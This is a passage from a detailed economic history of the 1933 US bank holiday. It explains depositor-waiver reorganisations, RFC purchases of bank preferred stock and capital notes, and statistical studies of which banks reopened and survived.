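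The Act weighted creditors' consent by the size of their claims. At a bank that owed $1,000,000, the supporters of a plan had to hold claims of at least $750,000. A company with $260,000 on deposit could block the plan on its own, but 1,500 savers with $100 each could not, because together they held only $150,000. If large depositors agreed to a plan that treated small depositors badly, the main protection was the Comptroller's duty to reject it.

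Claims that the plan would pay in full were not counted. Suppose the planners decided to repay all small accounts in full, at a cost of $100,000. They would then need the support of depositors and other creditors holding three-quarters of the remaining $900,000, or $675,000. Excluding the fully paid claims prevented the planners from winning the vote with the support of people who were giving up nothing. It also saved them from collecting signatures from hundreds of small depositors, although repaying those depositors in full left the larger ones to bear the whole loss.

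### A bank reorganised by its depositors

A hypothetical bank shows how such a plan could work. It owes its depositors $1,000,000, a little less than the average for the national banks still unlicensed at the end of May. Its books show assets of $1,100,000 and stock of $100,000. The new examination puts the fair value of the assets at only $750,000, so the bank writes off $350,000 of bad loans and defaulted bonds. Its depositors then agree to waive 30 per cent of their claims.

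| | Assets | Owed to depositors | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the bank's books | $1,100,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| After the examination | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | −$250,000 |
| After the waiver | $750,000 | $700,000 | $50,000 |

A waiver of 25 per cent would have made the bank's debts equal to its assets, but one more bad loan would then have made it insolvent again. Waiving an extra 5 per cent gives it a small reserve against losses. Its capital is still less than 7 per cent of its assets, compared with about 15 per cent for all member banks at the end of 1932. To reach 15 per cent, it would need about $74,000 of new money from private investors or the RFC.

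The written-off assets may still bring in some money. A farmer who has missed his payments might have a good harvest, or a railway might resume interest payments on its bonds. If the plan puts these assets into a trust that repays depositors up to the $300,000 they have waived, the amount they finally receive depends on how much the trust collects.

| Collected from written-off assets | Paid on each waived dollar | Total paid on each dollar of the original deposit |
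|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 70 cents |
| $90,000 | 30 cents | 79 cents |
| $180,000 | 60 cents | 88 cents |
| $300,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

A customer with $500 in this bank could use $350 when it reopened and would get another $45 if the trust collected $90,000. She could not safely count on the outcome in the last line of the table, because the trust would have to collect 86 per cent of the book value of assets that an examiner had just judged worthless.

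A receivership might have paid her a similar amount. If the receiver had to sell the bank's good assets quickly for four-fifths of their fair value, he would raise $600,000, or 60 cents on the dollar before expenses. Shareholders in a failed national bank could also be required at that time to pay in an additional amount, up to the face value of their stock. Collecting all of it, which was unlikely in a depression, would add $100,000 and raise the payment to 70 cents. Depositors would also receive whatever the bad assets brought in.

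The main advantages of the reorganisation are therefore that the customer has her $350 on the day the bank reopens and the town keeps a bank. The disadvantage is that the depositors' sacrifice may benefit the shareholders. The waiver created all $50,000 of the reorganised bank's capital. If the old shareholders keep their stock and contribute nothing, they own that $50,000, even though shareholders are supposed to lose everything before depositors lose anything. A fair plan could require them to put in money or give up stock. The Act contained no formula for this and left the Comptroller to decide what was fair.

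### The routes out of conservatorship

A reorganisation of this kind was one of five ways in which a conservatorship could end.

| Route | What happened to the bank | What happened to the old deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | It reopened under its own directors | Customers could use them in full |
| Reorganisation with a waiver | It reopened owing less | Customers could use the part they had not waived |
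| Sale to another bank | The buyer took over its good assets | The buyer paid the share it had agreed to take on |
| New charter | A newly organised bank took over its good assets | The new bank paid the share it had agreed to take on |
| Receivership | It closed for good | The receiver paid them in instalments |

An ordinary licence suited a bank that proved sound or whose owners had found enough capital to make it sound. Under section 205, the Comptroller could end a conservatorship if satisfied that doing so was safe and in the public interest, and he could attach conditions. Like any other member bank, the bank still needed a licence from the Secretary of the Treasury.

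A sale could be quick if a strong bank nearby wanted the business, but many towns had no such buyer. A new charter gave depositors a bank without the old one's bad loans and lawsuits, run by new managers if the organisers wished. But the organisers had to raise all its capital in a year when few people wanted to buy bank shares. In both cases the old bank kept the assets that nobody wanted, and a receiver might then collect what he could on them for the depositors. A receiver could also take over when no rescue was found.

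### How long the repairs took

The Federal Reserve Board's staff recorded what had happened to the unlicensed member banks by the end of May. The figures below list national banks separately from state member banks, which had no access to Title II.

| | National banks | State member banks |
|---|---|---|
| Without a licence on 15 March | 1,428 | 221 |
| Licensed by 31 May | 347 | 54 |
| Liquidated, absorbed or converted | 55 | 14 |
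| Left the Federal Reserve | 0 | 24 |
| Still without a licence on 31 May | 1,029 | 134 |

The columns do not add up exactly, because a few banks joined the unlicensed group after 15 March, mostly when the Treasury revoked their licences.

The Treasury licensed 347 of the waiting national banks in eleven weeks, or about 32 a week. In March it had licensed roughly a thousand member banks a day. Some of the 347 had probably needed only a closer look at their files, so fewer than that had gone through a full reorganisation. Another 30 newly organised national banks also received licences in those weeks, but the staff did not record how many of them replaced closed banks.

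By the end of May, 24 per cent of the national banks waiting on 15 March had a licence, the same share as among state member banks. This suggests that the power to overrule a minority did little to speed up reopenings in the first months, perhaps because banks were still waiting for examinations or looking for capital. The comparison is rough because many states had passed their own emergency laws.

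Awalt had told the Senate on 9 March that about 5,300 national banks could open under the new law. The Treasury had licensed 4,506 by 15 March, so his estimate implied that about 800 more could open. By the end of May, it had licensed fewer than 400 more. Awalt had given no date for reaching 5,300, and the Act set no time limit for a conservatorship.

Most of the delay came from work that had to be done locally. An examiner had to visit the bank and value its loans. Its directors, or a committee of depositors, then had to draw up a plan, give reasonable notice of it and collect the written consents. If the average account at the invented bank was $500, it had 2,000 depositors, and the organisers might need more than a thousand signatures. They often also had to find new shareholders in a town where the bank's closure had tied up most people's money.

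Examining the 1,428 unlicensed banks would alone have taken the Comptroller's examiners six weeks at their normal rate of about 230 visits a week, even if they had visited no licensed banks. The work was also unevenly spread, with more than a third of the national banks still waiting at the end of May in the Chicago and Cleveland districts. Awalt describes the reorganisations as "a tremendous job" for which the Comptroller's office had to grow to twice its normal size. Many of the new staff must have learned the work as they did it.

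The Federal-American National Bank and Trust Company of Washington spent seven and a half months in conservatorship before going into receivership. Associate Justice Groner, in a later lawsuit involving its receiver, records that the Comptroller appointed a conservator on 14 March 1933 and a receiver on 1 November.

Reopenings slowed among banks of all kinds. Jaremski and colleagues find that only about 1,500 more banks reopened in the three months after the first wave. In their later article, they count nearly 4,000 banks that had to reorganise or never reopened.

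### The stricter standard after March

Awalt wanted officials to be stricter once the first rush was over, which made reopening harder for the banks still waiting.

The change made sense because by April most member banks were open and depositors were returning their money, so keeping one more weak bank shut did less harm than it would have in March. If a bank failed soon after a reorganisation, its depositors would lose money a second time, and people might start to doubt the banks that had opened in March.

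But the higher standard meant that depositors at similar banks could fare very differently. The hypothetical bank that passed the March test had deposits of $900,000 and assets worth $960,000 with its bonds at cost, or $880,000 with them at market prices. It would have reopened with every deposit intact if it had been licensed in March. If it had missed the first round and an examiner had then insisted on market prices, its depositors would have had to waive $70,000, nearly 8 cents on the dollar, to give it $50,000 of capital. New money from shareholders or the RFC, or a rise in bond prices, could have prevented this loss. Otherwise, depositors would have lost money because of a delay that might have had nothing to do with the bank's condition.

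Awalt writes in his memoir that officials reopened or reorganised banks wherever they could, "all of them on a sound basis". He had been less confident when he warned Roosevelt on 11 March. The new examinations gave him better grounds for confidence, though he was also describing work he had helped to direct. He ran the office until Roosevelt appointed J. F. T. O'Connor as Comptroller later in 1933, then became a deputy again.

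President Roosevelt later came to dislike strict supervision. In September 1934 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he backed charges that examiners were obstructing good loans (headline cited in Conti-Brown and Vanatta). The complaint was about lending by banks that were already open, but at the time conservators were still running some of the banks closed in March 1933.

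## New capital: how the RFC bought shares in banks

To repair a bank whose losses had used up its capital, either its depositors had to waive part of what it owed them or somebody had to put in new money. Private investors had little to offer in 1933, so the government supplied much of the money through the RFC. The RFC had already spent thirteen months lending to weak banks, with poor results.

### Why the RFC's loans did not save weak banks

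The RFC opened in February 1932 to lend to banks, railways and other borrowers. *The Effects of Reconstruction Finance Corporation Assistance on Michigan's Banks' Survival* (Calomiris, Mason and colleagues, 2012) describes the terms of its loans. The law allowed loans of up to three years, but most ran for less than six months. The RFC charged more than the Reserve Banks did and demanded collateral it could easily sell.

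An RFC loan gave a bank cash but added an equal debt, so the bank had no more capital than before. It also tied up some of the bank's assets as collateral. In April 1932 the RFC lent the Reno National Bank a little over $1.1 million against more than $3 million of the bank's best securities. The bank then had few good assets left to sell or pledge if more depositors wanted their money. If the bank failed, the RFC would be repaid from those securities before depositors received anything from them.

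The hypothetical bank from the March sorting has $900,000 of deposits, $100,000 in cash and bonds with a market price of $220,000. If it borrowed $80,000 from the RFC to pay departing depositors and pledged all its bonds, about the same proportion as in Reno, it would have only its $100,000 of cash to meet further withdrawals, or 12 cents for each remaining dollar of deposits. If it sold the bonds instead, it would have 29 cents. But selling them would wipe out the capital on its books, so its managers had good reason to borrow.

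RFC loans became less attractive to banks in August 1932, when the names of new borrowers became public. Bankers feared that depositors would take a loan as a sign of trouble. The economist Butkiewicz notes that banks repaid more than they borrowed in September and November that year.

Yale New Bagehot's case study *US Reconstruction Finance Corporation* cites Anbil and Vossmeyer, who attribute the low demand for RFC loans more to the lack of confidentiality than to the collateral requirements. They argue that the RFC was lenient about collateral in practice and readily renewed its loans. The lack of confidentiality explains why some banks did not borrow, but not why many that did borrow remained weak. A bank that had lost its capital needed money that it did not have to repay in six months.

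### Why banks could not sell ordinary shares

Companies usually raise new capital by selling common stock, or ordinary shares. But common stock in a national bank carried double liability, so if the bank failed, its receiver could charge shareholders up to the face value of their stock. The law also allowed assessments on common shareholders to restore a bank's lost capital while it was still open. Few people wanted to take these risks after three years of bank failures.

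Awalt credits Franklin Fort with the solution. Fort was president of the Lincoln National Bank of Newark, New Jersey, and a former Republican congressman. In early March 1932 he suggested to President Hoover that banks issue preferred stock or debentures, a form of long-term debt, which would carry no double liability. Hoover seemed to like the idea and sent him to John Pole, then Comptroller of the Currency. Pole objected because Congress had created the RFC only weeks earlier, and he feared how another law to help banks would affect the public.

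Fort tried again in January 1933 over lunch with Awalt, who had taken over from Pole. Awalt liked the plan but wanted the RFC to buy the stock, because he expected that to help more banks than private investors would. The next day they put the idea to the RFC's chairman, Charles Miller, whose board was lukewarm. Ogden Mills, the Treasury Secretary, was willing to have a bill drafted, and Walter Wyatt of the Federal Reserve Board helped write it.

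Melvin Traylor, president of the First National Bank of Chicago, then told Awalt that his bank needed more capital but could not sell common stock to the public. He thought he could sell preferred stock if the law allowed it. Mills and Awalt sent him to Senator Carter Glass, who asked for the draft the same afternoon but never introduced it. Congress passed it on 9 March, a year after Fort's first proposal, as Title III of the Emergency Banking Act. The final version also let the RFC buy the preferred stock. An earlier law might have saved some banks, though most bankers were still refusing the RFC's money in the summer of 1933.

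### The terms

The Emergency Banking Act (US Congress, *An Act to provide relief in the existing national emergency in banking*, 1933) set some of the terms for the RFC's share purchases. The RFC added others in a circular for applicants, which Yale New Bagehot summarises.

| Subject | What the bank and the RFC agreed |
|---|---|
| Dividend | At most 6 per cent a year, with missed payments carried forward |
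| Rank in a failure | Behind depositors and other creditors, ahead of common shareholders |
| Further liability | None, so the RFC could lose only what it had paid |
| Common dividends | None while preferred dividends were overdue, and limited after that |
| Control | "Substantial voting rights" for the RFC and understandings about general policy |
| Repayment | A substantial part of the bank's net profits went towards buying back the stock |
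| Information | Reports on the bank's operations and policies when the RFC asked for them |

The bank did not have to pledge any assets, and because the stock ranked behind deposits, the RFC's money protected depositors.

Applicants had to show that they could earn enough to pay 6 per cent, but the RFC charged 5 per cent at first and later cut the rate to 4 and then 3.5 per cent. On $50,000 of stock, this lowered a bank's yearly payment from $2,500 to $1,750. Bankers asked for 3 per cent. Many of them were paying 10 to 60 days late, so Jesse Jones, by then the RFC's chairman, offered 3 per cent only to banks that paid promptly.

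Missing a dividend did not put a bank in default, as missing a loan payment would have. But a bank that missed two years of 5 per cent dividends on $50,000 of preferred stock had to pay the RFC the missing $5,000 before it could pay its common shareholders anything.

The RFC could also use its votes to influence how a bank was run. Butkiewicz writes that its officials sometimes cut the pay of senior bank officers and occasionally insisted on new management. Time reported that when New York's National City Bank agreed to sell stock in autumn 1933, Jones promised that the government would not make a nuisance of itself at shareholders' meetings. By early 1934, according to Time's *Recovery*, he was dictating who should chair the biggest bank in the Midwest. Walker Todd, a former lawyer at the Cleveland Reserve Bank, later called the programme "one step short of nationalizing the banking system".

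### How the RFC valued a bank

A bank applied to one of about thirty RFC field offices with its latest examination report, a current statement of its condition and a list of the assets it had pledged to other lenders. Officials in Washington made the final decision. Under section 304 of the Act, the RFC could invest only if the Secretary of the Treasury found that the bank needed capital and, with the President's approval, asked the RFC to invest. The RFC could decline the request. Congress set no limit on total purchases and raised the RFC's borrowing limit by whatever amount they required.

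Under the circular, the RFC's requirements depended on how much a bank had lost. If the bank still had some capital, the RFC asked whether it gave "a reasonable margin of protection" for the new preferred stock, but did not define "reasonable". If the capital was gone, either shareholders, depositors or other investors had to buy stock that ranked below the RFC's, or creditors had to reduce their claims or let the RFC's stock rank ahead of them. If depositors also faced a loss, they and the other creditors first had to reduce their claims until the bank's debts no longer exceeded its assets.

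The circular required the "sound value" of a bank's assets to be at least equal to its liabilities, but Jones wrote in his memoir that 90 per cent was enough. With its bonds at market price, the hypothetical bank has $880,000 of assets against $900,000 of deposits, or 98 per cent, so it fails the test in the circular but passes the one in the memoir. The circular may have stated a rule that Jones's staff later relaxed, or "sound value" may have been flexible enough to close the gap. Jones also asked the Senate's banking committee to help him lower the threshold to 75 per cent, without success. If a bank of this size had been at that threshold, the RFC would have had to put in $225,000 just to bring its capital up to zero.

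This table shows how $50,000 from the RFC affects the hypothetical bank, and what changes if local investors then buy $50,000 of common stock.

| | Bonds at cost | Bonds at market price |
|---|---|---|
| Capital before | $60,000 | −$20,000 |
| After the RFC buys $50,000 of preferred stock | $110,000 | $30,000 |
| After local investors also put in $50,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 |

If the bonds are valued at cost, the RFC's purchase raises the bank's capital to about 11 per cent of its assets, and the original $60,000 protects the RFC against losses. If they are valued at market price, the purchase makes the bank solvent without any sacrifice by its depositors, but the bank then has only $30,000 of capital to back the $50,000 that the RFC paid. With the local money added, the bank's capital covers the RFC's stock in full, with a $30,000 margin.

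Another reason Jones wanted private money was that local investors often knew the borrowers, so their willingness to buy stock was some evidence that the bank was worth saving. He told Roosevelt that the RFC should get people in each community to put some of their own money into the stock. In the new bank in Detroit, local interests and the RFC each supplied half the capital.

Banks often wrote down their old stock when they sold shares to the RFC. The Federal Reserve Board's *Interpretation of Banking Act of 1933* (1934) records a request from a state member bank in a town of fewer than 3,000 people. The bank wanted to reduce its $40,000 of capital by $20,000 and then sell the RFC $20,000 of preferred stock. Its total capital would not change, but a reduction of this kind lets a bank write off bad assets against its old shareholders' stake.

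### Capital notes for state banks

Title III let national banks issue preferred stock regardless of other laws, but Congress did not give state banks the same power. Most states did not allow their banks to issue preferred stock. In New York, double liability applied to all bank stock, including preferred, so a purchase there could have exposed the RFC to further claims.

Congress amended the Act on 24 March 1933 to let the RFC buy capital notes and debentures from state banks that could not issue preferred stock free of double liability. A capital note was legally a debt that paid interest and carried no shareholder's liability, but it could absorb losses, so it worked much like preferred stock. A circular by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (1933) lists these purchases alongside purchases of preferred stock and loans secured by it.

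The notes were useful only if supervisors counted them as capital. According to Kobayashi (小林) in *不良債権と公的資本（下）* ("Bad Debts and Public Capital"), the Federal Reserve at first refused to count them. In November 1933 it reached a compromise with the RFC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and a law of June 1934 confirmed that notes held by the RFC counted as capital at member banks. New York's state banks received half of the money the RFC spent on notes and debentures.

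### The slow start

By the end of September 1933 the RFC had paid out only $63 million for bank capital. Many bankers disliked its voting rights and its limits on dividends. They also worried that depositors who had learned to distrust banks that borrowed from the RFC might distrust banks that sold it stock. Others thought cash was better protection. Jones recalled one bank that boasted of being 110 per cent liquid. Such banks often built up their cash by calling in loans, which could ruin the borrowers.

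Jones scolded bankers in a radio address on 1 August and again on 5 September at the American Bankers Association's convention in Chicago, where he told them to "be smart, for once" and sell stock to the RFC. They took it badly, and at a dinner that evening he told them that more than half the banks represented there were insolvent and that nobody knew it better than they did. His remark is weak evidence of how many banks were insolvent, because he was trying to shame his audience into applying.

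In Jones's own account, the speeches brought a rush of applications, as many as 100 a day by the end of the year. But in October, Time's *Business & Finance* reported that the RFC had still not persuaded a large bank to issue preferred stock, though it had been trying since the convention. Jones was offering a "double blue eagle" to any bank that sold him some, a play on the blue eagle that businesses displayed to show support for the government's recovery programme. He wanted the big city banks to go first so that small banks in real need of capital would not be "bashful", as Time put it.

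Chicago's Continental Illinois bank agreed in October to sell $50 million of preferred stock. Manufacturers Trust Company received $25 million on 28 October, and National City and Chase National in New York later sold $50 million each. The banks' accounts suggest that some of them needed the money, although Time later described such sales as a patriotic gesture by "super-solvent institutions". National City cut the stated value of its common stock from $124 million to $77.5 million, and Chase from $148 million to $100 million. These reductions were nearly as large as the amounts raised from the RFC, and they gave both banks room to write off losses. Jones later claimed that fewer than twenty of the banks that took RFC capital did not need it.

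Deposit insurance gave bankers a stronger reason to apply. The Banking Act of June 1933 created the FDIC, which would insure each depositor for up to $2,500 from 1 January 1934. Insolvent banks were not eligible. A national bank without insurance by 1 July 1934 would go into conservatorship or receivership, and a state member bank would have to leave the Federal Reserve. In October, Roosevelt promised on the radio that the government would build up the banks' capital so that they would be in sound condition when the insurance began.

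The timing suggests this deadline mattered more than Jones's speech. The RFC approved nearly 2,300 applications for bank capital in the last quarter of 1933, and by the end of the year it had paid out $264 million, more than four times the September total. Calomiris and colleagues conclude that participation became widespread only when deposit insurance started in 1934. But the speech, the big banks' sales and the deadline all fell within four months, so no one can measure their effects separately.

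### Did the Treasury certify weak banks as solvent?

Jones writes in his memoir that in mid-December 1933, as the insurance deadline approached, more than 2,000 banks in what he called the RFC's "hospital" were still too weak to qualify, and some officials feared another panic if the public found out. He says he made a bargain in late December with Henry Morgenthau, Woodin's successor at the Treasury. The Treasury would certify the banks as solvent, and the RFC would make them solvent within six months.

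Yale New Bagehot repeats the story and describes the banks in the hospital as in conservatorship. But the public already knew that a bank in conservatorship was in trouble, so news that it did not qualify for insurance would hardly have caused a panic. The bargain makes more sense if many of the 2,000 were open banks whose weakness was not public.

Roosevelt's *Letter to Jesse Jones on a Plan to Admit Non-Member State Banks*, from late 1933, helps narrow down which open banks these could have been. He explained that national banks and state member banks would get insurance automatically on 1 January, while the roughly 8,600 nonmember banks had to apply and pass an examination. A certificate would therefore have mattered most for nonmember banks, which the Treasury did not supervise. Roosevelt did not mention a Treasury certificate for either group, so Morgenthau may have given the FDIC an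 informal assurance instead. Automatic insurance also meant that a weak member bank with a licence did not have to prove its solvency again by 1 January, even though only solvent banks were supposed to join.

Later events are consistent with such a bargain. All but 141 of about 14,500 banks joined the FDIC in 1934, according to Calomiris and colleagues, and the RFC approved 5,386 applications for bank capital that year, more than twice as many as in 1933. Many banks therefore seem to have received insurance first and capital afterwards, much as Awalt had planned for the March reopenings. Jones's promise to recapitalise the banks is plausible, but he is the only source for the figure of 2,000 banks and the terms of the certificate.

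### How much the RFC invested

The RFC put about $1.17 billion into banks, nearly all of it by the end of 1935. That was equal to 22 per cent of the $5.41 billion of capital and reserves that member banks alone had at the end of 1932. Histories often describe the RFC's investment as a third of all bank capital at the peak. That higher share probably comes from comparing the investment with the face value of the banks' stock, leaving out their reserves, or with a total that losses had already reduced.

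Counts of the banks that received capital also differ. On 5 June 1935, McKee and Jones (1935), in *Statement of Jesse H. Jones, Chairman of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation*, reported 6,401 completed cases and 218 more under way. Later totals are higher partly because the programme continued and partly because some banks received more than one kind of help.

| Source | Banks | What the figure covers |
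|---|---|---|
| McKee and Jones | 6,401 | Purchases completed by June 1935 |
| Butkiewicz | Almost 6,800 | All banks assisted |
| Yale New Bagehot | 6,868 | Banks assisted by the end of 1940, each counted once |
| Kobayashi | 7,360 | 4,174 sales of preferred stock, 2,913 of notes and 273 loans against preferred stock, added together |
| Yale New Bagehot | 7,389 | All forms of help, with some banks counted more than once |

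The lowest figure in use, 6,105, is smaller than the number of purchases the RFC had completed by June 1935, so it must refer to an earlier date or a narrower group. A count of 6,868 would mean that the RFC invested in nearly half of all American banks. The RFC also approved purchases at about 1,000 other banks that found they did not need the money.

In June 1935 the RFC was receiving regular dividends or interest on 85 per cent of its investments. The Federal Reserve Board's *Retirement by State member banks of preferred stock, capital notes and debentures* (1935) shows that six months later the Board was already identifying state member banks that could safely repay the RFC. Jones had expected repayment to take up to twenty years. By his account, all but 392 of the banks had finished repaying by 1951. The RFC lost $13.7 million, just over 1 per cent of what it had invested, and 206 of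 the banks later closed. Calomiris and colleagues point out that the small loss understates the subsidy, because no private investor in 1933 would have taken the same risk at the same price.

### Whether politics decided who got the money

The RFC had become controversial in 1932, when it approved loans of about $90 million to a Chicago bank headed by Charles Dawes, who had recently chaired the RFC. With so many banks applying for capital, a politician might reasonably have hoped to get some for his constituents.

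The statistical evidence on political influence is mixed. The economist Randall Kroszner found that states with a member on the House banking committee received significantly more RFC help, while a seat on the Senate committee made no difference. Joseph Mason, who co-wrote the Michigan study, added variables to Kroszner's analysis and found that political factors were poor predictors of who received RFC loans. This finding is about loans, so it is only indirect evidence about preferred stock.

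Mason argues that the RFC's structure protected it from political pressure because it did not depend on Congress for money each year, its staff judged the collateral offered, and its field offices had to make a profit. This protection was weaker for bank capital than for ordinary loans, because section 304 required the Treasury and the President to approve every purchase of bank shares. The studies looked for patterns across states and parties but did not test whether bankers with friends at the RFC did better. Calomiris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured this.

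### Did the new capital keep banks alive?

Simply comparing banks that received RFC help with banks that did not would be misleading, because the RFC chose which banks to help. It turned away hopeless cases, which makes its money look more effective than it was. It also helped banks that were weaker than average, which makes the money look less effective.

Calomiris and colleagues tried to overcome this problem using 209 member banks in Michigan. They had accounts from December 1931, before the RFC existed, and recorded when each bank received help and whether it went into receivership or voluntary liquidation. They studied RFC loans up to February 1933 and preferred stock from March 1933 to December 1934. Of the 209 banks, 92 received loans. Of the 195 still in the sample in March 1933, 54 sold preferred stock to the RFC, most of them in 1934.

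The economists then looked for instruments, which are characteristics that made a bank more likely to get help but did not directly affect its chance of failing. Their main instrument was the number of other banks where a bank kept deposits, especially in New York and Chicago. The RFC had reason to rescue a bank with many such links, because a bank in trouble would withdraw those deposits and could weaken the banks that held them. But having many links should not have made the bank's own loans any worse. The economists also used county characteristics such as population, unemployment rate and the share of workers in manufacturing. They predicted each bank's chance of receiving help using these instruments and the bank's accounts, then used the prediction to estimate how that help affected its chance of failing. They allowed for differences in size, capital, borrowing, slow assets and foreclosed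 property, and ran one version with all the variables and another with fewer.

| | RFC loans | Preferred stock |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of banks that received it | 10% | 7% |
| Failure rate of the others | 7% | 26% |
| Estimated effect on the chance of failure, full version | −6 points | −38 points |
| Estimated effect, shorter version | −3 points | −85 points |

Neither estimate for loans is statistically significant. The full estimate for preferred stock is significant at the 5 per cent level, and the shorter one only at the 10 per cent level.

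Timing explains part of the gap in failure rates between banks that sold preferred stock and those that did not. Twenty-three banks failed in 1933, before most of the stock purchases took place, and so could not sell stock in 1934. Among banks still in existence at the start of 1934, 7 per cent of those that received capital by the end of that year failed, compared with 11 per cent of the rest. Instrumental variables can correct for this bias, but the result then depends heavily on how good the instruments are.

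These estimates are open to doubt. Manufacturing employment could affect a bank's survival directly, since towns that depended on car factories had their own troubles in the Depression. In the shorter version, the instruments are also weak predictors of which banks received help. The estimates are too large to apply to an average bank, because only about 20 per cent of the banks in the later period failed. Preferred stock therefore could not have cut the average chance of failure by 38 percentage points, let alone 85. Allowing for statistical error, the full estimate could be anywhere from about 6 to 71 points. Yale New Bagehot cites a smaller effect from a 2013 version of the study, in which banks with preferred stock were 17 to 20 per cent less likely to fail.

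The estimate for loans is also imprecise. It is compatible with loans having cut the risk of failure by about 30 percentage points or raised it by nearly 20. The economists could not detect a benefit, but the data do not rule one out.

Other evidence supports the contrast between loans and capital. In the economists' study of how long banks survived, those that waited longer for preferred stock failed sooner, while the timing of loans made no clear difference. Mason had earlier found that, among member banks in the Chicago Federal Reserve district, loans did not prevent failures and may have made them more likely, whereas preferred stock helped banks of middling risk survive. Both studies cover the Midwest and leave out nonmember banks, which were most of the country's banks, so the size of the national effect is unknown.

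The RFC also wanted banks to lend more. At the typical Michigan bank that survived, loans fell by almost half between the end of 1931 and the end of 1935. The Michigan study estimates that preferred stock made surviving banks' loans at least 50 per cent larger than they would otherwise have been, while Mason found no clear increase in the Chicago district. Nationally, according to Butkiewicz, bank loans fell from $22.2 billion in June 1933 to $20.2 billion in June 1935, even though deposits grew by a quarter. Banks put much of the new money into securities, and it is unclear whether they were unwilling to lend or had too few creditworthy borrowers.

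## How accurate the sorting was

Of the 16,790 commercial banks in business at the start of the holiday, 11,793 (about 70 per cent) had fully reopened by the end of March 1933, according to *Lessons from the Federal Bank Holiday of 1933*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Officials had chosen these banks within days, using old reports. Some of the choices must have been wrong, but it is hard to say how many.

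### Two kinds of mistake

Officials could err by licensing an unsound bank or by holding back a sound one. Licensing an unsound bank put its remaining depositors at risk and, if the bank soon failed, could discredit Roosevelt's promise. Holding back a sound bank needlessly froze its customers' money and could leave a town without a bank. A stricter test would have let through fewer unsound banks but held back more sound ones. Dighe concludes that officials preferred to open too many banks rather than too few because so much depended on public confidence.

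Unsound banks that received licences are easier to identify than sound banks that officials held back, because an unsound bank may close again, ask for capital or fail a later examination. The best evidence that a bank was wrongly held back would be a new examination that found nothing wrong, followed by a reopening with every deposit intact and no new capital. Counts of late licences include both these banks and others that reopened only after shareholders, depositors or the RFC had repaired their finances.

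Any estimate of the mistakes also depends on how one values the banks' assets. The hypothetical bank from the March sorting was solvent with its bonds valued at cost but not at market price, so licensing it counts as a mistake only at market price.

### What predicted a licence

Jaremski and colleagues tried to work out statistically what had guided officials' choices. They took each bank's June 1932 balance sheet from the Rand McNally directory and looked for characteristics that predicted whether the bank would be fully open by 29 March 1933. Their main model, a logit regression, estimates how each characteristic changes the probability of reopening when the others stay the same. It also accounts for the bank's age and type of charter, its county's population, farms and election results, the other banks in town, and the state.

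The best predictors came from the balance sheet. A bank was more likely to reopen in March if it had:

- more cash and balances at other banks, relative to its deposits
- more total assets
- more capital, relative to its assets
- fewer loans, relative to its assets.

Cash holdings were the best single predictor of whether a bank reopened. This is slightly surprising, because the Treasury had replaced a test of liquidity with one of solvency by the time it issued licences. But a bank with plenty of cash was also easier to judge, since nobody had to estimate what the cash was worth. National banks and state member banks were more likely to reopen than nonmember banks with similar accounts.

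The full model correctly classified 77.4 per cent of the banks, but the economists had fitted it to those same banks, which tends to inflate accuracy. They therefore tested five kinds of model, including neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees), on banks not used to train them. They trained each model on a random fifth of the banks, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this twenty times. They left out information about which state each bank was in. The models' combined predictions were right about 76 per cent of the time.

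A guess that every bank would reopen would have been right 69 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 banks, that guess would be wrong for 310 and the models' predictions for about 240. Using information on balance sheets, counties and neighbouring banks therefore removed less than a quarter of the errors.

Both 2023 versions of the working paper give these figures. Jaremski and colleagues published the article in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2025, and its abstract still describes the reopening process as sending "noisy signals about banks' health".

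The model measures how closely officials' decisions followed the published accounts, not how accurate those decisions were. If officials had licensed every bank that reported plenty of cash, including fraudulent ones, the model would have predicted their decisions very well. The accounts were also nine months old, used the banks' own asset valuations, and omitted income and expected loan losses. Officials had examination reports that listed doubtful loans, so if they were doing their job well, their decisions should sometimes have differed from the model's predictions.

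State policy explains some of the other wrong predictions. Vermont, for example, seems to have put all its nonmember banks under restrictions. A model that did not account for a bank's state would have wrongly predicted that the stronger Vermont banks would open fully.

Another part of the study suggests that officials did pick out stronger banks. Jaremski and colleagues followed national banks from 1928 to 1940. In 1929, the banks that would reopen in March 1933 looked much like those that would reopen later that year. By 1932, the March group had 6.6 per cent more assets, and its ratios of cash to deposits and capital to assets were higher by 2.1 and 1.7 percentage points respectively. These gaps are modest, but the comparison covers only banks that survived until 1940. Including banks that never reopened would probably have widened them.

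Chance or local circumstances also seem to have mattered. In many states, every bank in one county reopened quickly while fewer than 60 per cent did in the county next door. Some neighbouring counties had banks of different quality, but the economists attribute much of the variation to politics and to delays with no apparent reason.

### Harriman National Bank

Harriman National Bank and Trust Company, in New York City, shows why a decision that contradicts a model's prediction may still be correct. According to its 1932 accounts, the bank was large and had plenty of liquid assets, and every model predicted that it would reopen early, but it did not. In 1934 a court convicted the bank's president of bank fraud.

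The officials knew of a criminal investigation into the bank that did not appear in its accounts. The investigation had been under way since April 1932, according to Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*. By 13 March the bank was the only member of the New York Clearing House Association, the group of leading city banks, that had not reopened.

Harriman counts as a prediction error in Jaremski and colleagues' statistics, although keeping it shut was almost certainly right. The claim in NBER's summary that officials working quickly opened "objectively weaker banks sooner than stronger ones" also needs caution, because a bank with weaker accounts may have had honest managers and reliable borrowers, and Harriman would have counted as one of the stronger banks.

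But the Harriman case is weak evidence that the March review was thorough, because officials did not need a review to notice a bank that had been under criminal investigation for eleven months. It fits Conti-Brown and Vanatta's argument that supervisors knew about many bad banks before the holiday but could not close them. Harriman had stayed open throughout the investigation, and the holiday allowed officials to keep it shut without first singling it out.

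### Signs of political influence

Banks were also less likely to reopen in March in counties that had swung towards Roosevelt in 1932 after voting differently in 1930. Jaremski and colleagues suggest that officials may have been trying to win votes in places that did not yet firmly support him. When they compared banks within the same state, the 1932 vote still helped to predict reopenings but the 1930 vote did not.

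A simpler possible explanation is that the counties that suffered most in the Depression had the most reason to turn against Hoover and probably also had the weakest banks. The model controls for each bank's accounts, but accounts at book value would not show how many local borrowers had stopped paying. Officials would also probably have struggled to use licences to win votes county by county, because Treasury staff barely had time to read the bank files and the states licensed about three-fifths of all banks.

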